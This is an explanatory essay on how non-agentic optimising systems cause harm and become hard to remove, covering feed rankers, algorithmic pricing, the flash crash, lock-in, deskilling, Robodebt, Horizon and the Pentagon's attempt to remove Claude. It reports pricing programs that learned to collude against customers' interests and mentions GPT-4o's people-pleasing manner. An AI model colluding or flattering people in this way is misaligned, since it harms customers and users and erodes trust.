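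The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes an experiment on X. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added them to other people's, while control groups kept the feed that X gave them.

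On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. These changes are large for one week, but the estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming.

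One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in their emotions.

Neither change significantly affected how much people used X or how often they shared posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mainly because it favours political posts in general. If so, a platform could show less hostility without losing much business.

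Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move in participants' feeds, so their experiment measures how hostile posts affect readers, not how many of those posts X's own ranker adds. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who already saw some political content, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended.

### Switching a feed ranker on and off

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed rankers were politically harmless. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a university institute's summary, reports that these users' political attitudes did not detectably change, although they spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, though Facebook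 users saw less uncivil content. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments that reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and these also left attitudes unchanged.

The chronological-feed experiment took the ranker away from people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, tested both removing a ranker and adding one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

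The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

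None of the figures in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many people. If switching the ranker off undid its influence, the column would show falls about as large as the rises on the left.

Gauthier and colleagues think the influence persists through the accounts people follow. The ranker showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Users new to the ranker began to follow conservative activists, whose accounts would stay in their feeds if they later turned it off. At the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Relatively few participants supplied this data, but it is the most direct sign that switching back would not restore the old feed.

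However, nobody in the experiment had the ranker switched on and then off again. The people who lost it were a different group from those who gained it, and most of them had probably never changed X's default setting. Their opinions may have stayed the same because the ranker's influence lasted, or because it had never influenced them much. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

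People will disagree about whether a conservative shift is a harm, but it shows that a ranker can change opinions on matters unrelated to engagement. The researchers cannot say why X's ranker leaned that way. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, may have contributed, but an earlier study found that Twitter's 2016 ranker, built long before he bought the company, also favoured right-wing posts.

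Opinion shifted modestly overall, by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change. The result on hostility seems to conflict with the browser-extension experiment, but the extension moved only the most hostile posts, while switching the ranker affected posts of all kinds, including entertainment and news.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

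A company can lose customers by charging more than its competitors. But if all the companies in a market keep prices high, and punish any company that cuts its prices, they can all earn more at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and those who enforce competition law normally look for an agreement between the companies.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pricing programs can learn to collude without an agreement to do so. They put the programs in a simulated market and had each one maximise its own company's long-run profit. The objective did not account for the harm higher prices do to customers.

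The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each possible price has proved in each situation. In these simulations, the situation consists of the prices that the companies charged recently. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. Suppose δ is 0.95, and two programs that keep their prices high each earn 8 per round. Keeping the price high is then worth 8 + 0.95 × 160 = 160. A program that undercuts the other might earn 12 this round. But if a price war follows, the best value in the next situation may be only 150, which would make undercutting worth 12 + 0.95 × 150 = 154.5. A program that has tried both will therefore keep its price high.

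These numbers are invented, but the simulated programs behaved in much this way. When one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Prices usually settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive price. Collusion weakened with more companies but remained substantial with three or four.

Q-learning is a borderline case of agency, because the program takes later rounds into account. But it has no model of the market or its competitors. It learns from experience which prices tend to be profitable after which other prices, and its table contains nothing about agreements, customers or the law.

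The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behaviour settled. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and leave the question of speed open. They also didn't know what software real companies use.

### Petrol stations and rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found came at about the time the software spread.

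Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because business is already improving. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters' decision is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In the 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that the software did more than get better at predicting demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors. An earlier version, from 2020, looked at places with exactly two stations. Margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. That figure predates the published study's revisions, so it is better as an illustration of the pattern than as a precise estimate.

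In a summary of the research, Clark and Ershov say the software "may have softened competition". Their caution is appropriate because the researchers inferred from prices who used the software and could not look inside it. The evidence fits the simulated collusion well but doesn't prove that real programs learned the same strategy.

American prosecutors had more evidence in the case of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the software used confidential information shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions. Because the landlords had supplied data to a common system, the government did not have to argue that separate programs had learned to collude by themselves.

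RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, about a year after the lawsuit began, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. ProPublica reports that the company agreed to stop surveying landlords for confidential information and using such data to recommend rents. It can also no longer train its software on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The settlement lasts seven years but could end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

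A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, WSOC-TV reports. Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, also settled. The judge approved Greystar's agreement in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and a final judgment covering LivCor followed that July (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*).

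RealPage can keep selling rent-pricing software. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" and tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before. This probably understates the change, since the software loses competitors' confidential data, the feature prosecutors objected to most. The settlements came without a trial, so no court has established how much the software raised rents.

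### A selling program that ignored the price

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American financial markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon after, according to the market regulators' preliminary report (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

In their final report, regulators traced the May 6 flash crash to a trader who wanted to protect an existing investment in shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have passed the order to a broker or managed the sale personally, but used an automated program. The program was set to sell an amount each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

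Trading volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is often reasonable because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that standing orders to buy E-Mini contracts had already fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion when the program started at 2.32 pm.

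High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. When such traders quickly resell contracts to one another, each resale counts as volume. The selling program aimed for 9% of volume, so if resales raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, its sales would rise from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, although nobody new wanted to own the contracts. Selling all 75,000 at that share of volume required about 830,000 contracts to change hands, and the program finished within 20 minutes.

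The regulators later warned that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large sales, especially when prices are moving sharply. The program followed its instructions throughout. A simple rule to stop selling once the price had fallen too far might have prevented much of the damage.

This was a single event, so we can't test what would have happened that afternoon without the program. Investors were already nervous, and other traders' software responded in ways that made things worse. The program was therefore more a trigger than a complete explanation, and Kasirzadeh expects a final shock to work the same way in a fragile society.

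### What a far larger harm would require

Systems that are not agents have caused well-documented harm, but none of these cases came close to an existential catastrophe. Some of the measured effects are small, and there is no good reason to expect them to keep growing. For example, the 2.48-degree cooling in people's feelings after a week of hostile posts must level off or fade, because the same drop every week for a year would total 129 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

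The theorem on wrong objectives predicts disaster only if an optimiser can reduce something essential far enough. Feed rankers and rent software cannot do that by themselves. The health score affected something essential, but it only decided who got extra help. Government systems used to detect debts and fraud can do more serious harm to individuals, but they too are far from threatening humanity as a whole.

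Still, the studies could underestimate such systems' effects on a whole society. An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's alone, so it misses any change in what politicians and journalists decide to write. Similarly, where two petrol stations competed, margins rose only after both had the software, so a researcher who studied a pair with only one adopter would have concluded that the software was harmless.

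To cause an existential catastrophe, a system like these would have to control something people cannot live without, or weapons that could kill them, as the attack detector does in Critch's flash war. The damage would also have to outlast the error. Share prices recovered on the day of the flash crash because the program had used up nothing physical. If a similar program sold off a country's grain reserve during a famine, a later recovery in the price would not bring back the grain. That would be a national disaster, but it would threaten humanity only if many countries depended on similar programs that failed together.

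People would also have to fail to stop the harm in time. In most of these cases, researchers could detect the harm because they had something to compare the system with. X still offered a chronological feed, some petrol stations had no local competitors, and the hospital kept records of illness as well as costs. If every platform dropped its chronological feed, researchers could not repeat the experiment of turning on a ranking algorithm for people who had been using the chronological feed.

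## How optimising systems become hard to remove from markets and workplaces

Researchers could compare X's ranker with its chronological feed, and users could go back to that feed. Firms and workers can lose alternatives like this without anyone deciding to give them up. A system can become entrenched without planning or resisting removal, because the people who rely on it would lose a lot if it were removed.

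### How an early lead can settle a market

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. For example, a social network with more members gives each of them more to read. The Santa Fe Institute's page on W. Brian Arthur, the economist who worked out much of the theory, mentions Facebook's victory over Myspace.

Arthur published his best-known model in 1989. Customers arrive one at a time and choose between two systems, A and B. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, gives a version with the following values, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B:

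| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

A customer who prefers A gives up 2 units by choosing B, but gets back 0.1 units for each adopter in B's lead over A. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even this customer does better with B. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead keeps growing.

If both kinds of customer are equally common and arrive in random order, B's lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Arthur (1983) proved in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that one system will almost certainly take the whole market eventually, though nobody can predict which. With the numbers above, that takes about 440 customers on average. An early lead of ten customers would raise B's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%, even if the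 market went on to serve millions.

In this version, half the customers prefer each system, so neither is inferior. Arthur used different values to show how everyone could end up worse off. Suppose all customers initially value A at 10 and B at 4, but each adopter of A raises its value by 0.1 and each adopter of B raises its value by 0.3.

| Number who have adopted the system | Value of A | Value of B |
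|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first customer chooses A. That raises A to 10.1 and leaves B at 4, so the next customer chooses A too, and so does everyone after that. The 90 customers end up with a system worth 19 when they could have had one worth 31. This time A wins because it was better at the start, not because of luck.

The mistake also becomes more expensive to correct as more people choose A. To reverse it, someone would have to pay each new customer the difference in value until B caught up. That would cost 63 units in total if they started before anyone had chosen A, and about 383 if they started after 90 people had. A payment smaller than the difference would not change anyone's choice, which is why Arthur thought small subsidies could not undo lock-in.

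The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner has a good reason to pay the 63. The owner could sell B below cost at first and recover the money once B was worth more. Puffert, who defends the theory, replied that people often can't tell early on which system will turn out better.

An AI company with patient investors can afford early losses, so a better product probably has more of a chance than it had with Arthur's customers. But someone has to recognise that it is better. A hospital that judged health scores by how well they predicted costs would have seen no reason to pay for one that predicted illness.

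The most famous historical example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. Typing schools first taught touch typing on QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and more typists then learned the layout. Arthur mentions a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies in which its advantage was at most 6%. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can outlive the reasons for choosing it, but not that this does much harm.

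### The cost of changing over

Switching costs are the money, time and lost work involved in moving to another system. They tend to be high when many parts have to fit together. Puffert explains that railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. The distance between the rails has therefore outlasted all the equipment that early railways built for it.

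Companies that build their procedures around a particular AI model can also find that model hard to remove. When OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT in 2026, it let organisations turn some older ones back on for a limited period. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that this gave them time to adapt their workflows and finish projects.

Switching between language models is often technically easy, though. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), a programmer describes trying a new Chinese model on the day it came out. His software already worked with any supplier that copies OpenAI's interface, so he only had to enter a new address, API key and model name. The model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

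A bank would also have to test a new model for mistakes the old one didn't make. But even in medicine the technical work can be manageable. Obermeyer's team trained alternatives to the American health score on records that one hospital already had.

### Whether doctors lose their skills

An institution can return to human judgement only if its staff still have the necessary skills. The best-known evidence that AI erodes those skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI detector marks suspicious spots on the screen and leaves the rest to the doctor, so it is a clear example of tool AI.

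Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

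The doctors may have got used to the detector and looked less carefully without it. But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the fall in the detection rate remained after adjusting for age and sex. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so some of it may have been a return to normal after unusually high results.

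Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days when the detector was on, which is also less than before it arrived. The difference could be chance, but the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without a detector, then with one, then without one again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure that includes growths other than adenomas.

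| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The detector helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, but once it was gone, neither Norwegian group differed significantly from the first period. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result, because the figures for the experienced doctors are imprecise enough to allow a fall of about five points. The trial also used a different detector, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

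Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it followed only six doctors.

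The doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had all learned the procedure before the studies began. After using detectors for 30 years, a hospital would have hardly anyone who had ever worked without them. If these doctors turned out to be less skilled, the hospital could not switch the detector off without missing more adenomas, at least until it had retrained them.

### Many firms relying on a few suppliers

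Banks and insurers increasingly use AI they didn't build. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, examined how authorities monitor this. The FSB's press release lists three concerns about suppliers: how much a firm depends on a service (criticality), how few suppliers provide it (concentration), and how easily the firm could replace it (substitutability). According to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*, only a small number of companies supply the specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models behind generative AI.

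The authorities don't know how serious the problem is. According to the FSB's full report, dependence on suppliers is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems lack transparency. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks of the most advanced models, especially for cybersecurity. According to the FSB's summary, he called on financial institutions to make sure that their critical suppliers were resilient. Both documents warn about weaknesses, and neither reports a crisis caused by shared AI.

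Sharing a model makes its users more likely to all err at once, even if the model is no less accurate than the alternatives. Suppose each of ten banks uses a model with a 5% chance of missing a coming wave of defaults. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten trillion if the models fail independently, but 5% if the banks share one model. Each bank faces the same 5% risk either way, so none of them has much reason to pay extra for a model that its rivals don't use.

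A shared model would also be hard to withdraw. All ten banks would need a replacement at once, and other suppliers might not have enough computing power to serve them. A regulator who found a fault in the model might reasonably decide to leave it running while the supplier repaired it. That would be safer only if the fault did less damage than the interruption would.

### The penalty for stepping back alone

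Competition can push firms to adopt AI, and it can also hurt a firm that tries to give it up. Arthur's second example helps to explain why, assuming that existing customers can switch and that a system's value to them depends on how many people use it now. After 90 people have chosen A, anyone who moves to B alone gets a system worth 4 instead of 19. Each person would therefore lose by going first, even though all 90 would get a system worth 31 if they moved together.

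Something like this may have happened to typewriter makers. Arthur quotes a history of the typewriter according to which manufacturers that did not adopt QWERTY "disappeared without a trace". The German petrol stations are a more recent example. In an early estimate, margins rose only when two rival stations both used pricing software, so if one dropped it, both might lose the extra profit. But the estimate is based on stations that adopted the software, so the effect of giving it up is still a guess.

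The penalty for giving up a system depends on how much it helps. Experienced doctors in Norway found about as many polyps without the polyp detector as with it, so a clinic that employed only such doctors could probably have stopped using it without falling behind.

### Users who defend a system

People can also become attached to a system. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. Users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model for paying subscribers.

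OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's manner. The time and effort of switching were therefore part of the reason for the protest. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) also reports that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses. Users' resistance to its removal did not depend on GPT-4o acting to protect itself.

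Their success lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Three days before the deadline, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI went ahead. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model remained available to software developers, and that the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT the following month.

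The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers. Even so, 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000 people, enough to organise a noisy protest but too few to affect the company's income much. Users' attachment delayed the model's removal even though OpenAI wanted to retire it. Attachment would be a much greater obstacle if the owner also wanted to keep the system and only outsiders thought it was harmful.

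### Suppliers are easier to replace than AI

Few AI companies keep a lead for long, so dependence on any one of them is weaker than Arthur's model might suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

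Both of those models came from OpenAI, so the example doesn't prove that customers can easily leave. But Roodman and Bye suggest that competition is part of the explanation. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. This would make sense if the first company to reach a score could charge extra only until its rivals caught up.

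Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The real gap may be larger, since companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Some customers will always pay for the best model, but for many others, one three or four months behind would be good enough to make leaving their supplier a realistic threat. They would still need chips or cloud computing, where they may have less choice.

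Open weights make a harmful model harder to remove. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Falling costs also strengthen dependence on AI as such. A company that replaces Claude with Kimi no longer depends on its old supplier, but it is no closer to being able to work without AI. The cost of using AI for real work will probably fall more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that companies also pay for failed attempts, checks and human approval, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. If the cost of real work did fall as quickly as that of benchmark answers, a task for which AI now costs ten times as much as a person would cost less with AI in a year. People are nevertheless relying on AI more, and Stewart (2026) reports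 in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

Competition between suppliers does not necessarily correct a bad objective, which can stay entrenched even when customers switch products. For example, a hospital that replaced one cost-based health score with a more accurate one from another company would still be choosing patients by cost.

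## How automated systems become hard to remove from government and politics

People who depend on a government benefit can't get it elsewhere, whereas a hospital that distrusts its health score can buy another one. A faulty public system can therefore do harm for years without losing users. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, public bodies kept relying on faulty software long after people had warned them about it.

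The Australian, British and Dutch systems were simple programs, not powerful AI. The Australian one divided yearly incomes by 26, the British one kept shop accounts, and the Dutch one scored benefit claims for likely errors. They are good evidence of how institutions behave when a computer is wrong, though we can infer little from them about what advanced AI might do.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

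Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme averaged each person's income across the fortnights in a period and treated the average as what they had actually earned in each one.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses their job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Their income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, that average makes it look as if they were entitled to only $50 a fortnight while unemployed. The scheme would bill them for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although they owe nothing. The benefit rules here are invented, but any calculation that averages income this way goes wrong when income is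 uneven, as it often is for people who need welfare.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Counts of the victims differ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the party that was in opposition while the scheme ran, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

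Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not fit the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but ministers persisted for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal also rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The department could accept each defeat without changing the scheme, and the tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt rarely heard about them.

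A court case stopped Robodebt. Deanna Amato, supported by the public legal service Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In its 2023 report, the commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). It also heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

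### Dutch parents and the risk score

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefits in advance and checked many claims afterwards. From 2013 it scored new claims with a risk model trained on earlier cases and sent those with the highest scores to staff for review. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Most of the damage came from how officials treated parents they had begun to suspect, since the score did not take money from anyone by itself. A parent who could not prove one small payment to a childcare provider might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Many victims' troubles did not begin with the score, because officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

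The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had treated 232 families in one such group unfairly, and recommended compensation. A lawyer inside the tax office had given her superiors similar advice that March, and they had set it aside. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, dropped the strict reading of the law that it had upheld for years.

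A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It blamed the tax office, ministers, the courts, and parliament, which had passed the harsh law. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### Horizon's missing money

British post offices began using Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in 1999 and 2000. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold from its recorded transactions. If the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, counted less, the Post Office usually made them pay the difference and sometimes prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. But bugs in Horizon could make money seem to be missing when it wasn't.

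The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been wrongly convicted and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 may have killed themselves.

Subpostmasters complained about unexplained shortfalls from 2000. One of them, Alan Bates, lost his branch in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, and later helped organise the others. The magazine *Computer Weekly* told several of their stories in 2009. Investigators hired by the Post Office reported on bugs in 2013, and its prosecutions had largely stopped by 2015. The Post Office still defended the system in court until December 2019, when 555 claimants led by Bates won a High Court ruling that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls.

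Clearing people's names took longer. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but hundreds more still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about Bates caused public outrage. Parliament overturned most of them by law that May. Post offices were still using a version of the software in 2025.

### Why the warnings did not work

The Australian government had announced Robodebt as a measure that would save more than A$1 billion, so a minister who ended it would have had to find the money elsewhere. In the Netherlands, the tax office expected its extra fraud checks to pay for themselves through the money they recovered. In both countries, a wrongful debt looked like a success in the accounts until someone successfully challenged it.

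Most people could not easily challenge a Robodebt notice, because they had to prove the computer's calculation wrong. The system checked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might need payslips from a job they had left more than five years earlier. People who had lost their records or assumed the government was right often paid.

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters needed Horizon's technical records to produce that evidence, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled those records.

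A court that relies on the presumption also confuses how often the software is right with how often the shortfalls it reports are real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software is right 99.95% of the time but produces a false shortfall in one balance out of 2,000. The branches produce 144,000 balances a year, so 72 of them will show a false shortfall. To judge a particular shortfall, the court needs to know what share of all reported shortfalls are false, and it can't work that out from the software's overall accuracy alone.

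Officials had personal reasons to avoid finding out. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions was unreliable, which put past convictions in doubt. Admitting a fault in Horizon would therefore have meant admitting that innocent people might have gone to prison. Delay made such admissions harder. Robodebt raised debts against nearly 8,000 more people each month on average, so the cost of reversing it kept growing, much like the cost of switching away from the inferior technology in Arthur's model.

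Contracts made some of the evidence hard to get. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors, which subpostmasters' lawyers had to fight to see. Its staff could also change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office had long denied this. The Post Office had to pay extra if it requested more than a set amount of detailed transaction data in a year, which discouraged it from checking individual cases. Dutch officials had a related problem that no supplier had caused, because the risk model did not show them why a claim had scored highly.

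Robodebt continued until 2019 even though its error was not secret. Anyone could understand the arithmetic, and newspapers explained the mistake within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016. More transparent AI would make errors easier to find, but it would not give officials a reason to correct them.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government tried to remove Anthropic's AI model, Claude, after a dispute over how it could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The case is a good test of how quickly a determined government can replace a model it relies on. It provides little evidence about whether governments correct errors, because the government had no complaint about Claude as a product.

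The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent. It mostly summarised information and could not fire a weapon. But it was also part of Maven, a Palantir-built system that helped choose and rank targets in the war with Iran. Capital Brief, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that Claude stayed in use there after the ban.

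On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a company from sensitive military work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The second threat makes sense only if the Pentagon badly needed the model.

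Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to do so. A Pentagon memo of 5 March set a limit of 180 days, which ran out on 1 September. In the meantime, the government expected Anthropic to keep supplying a product that officials had formally labelled a danger.

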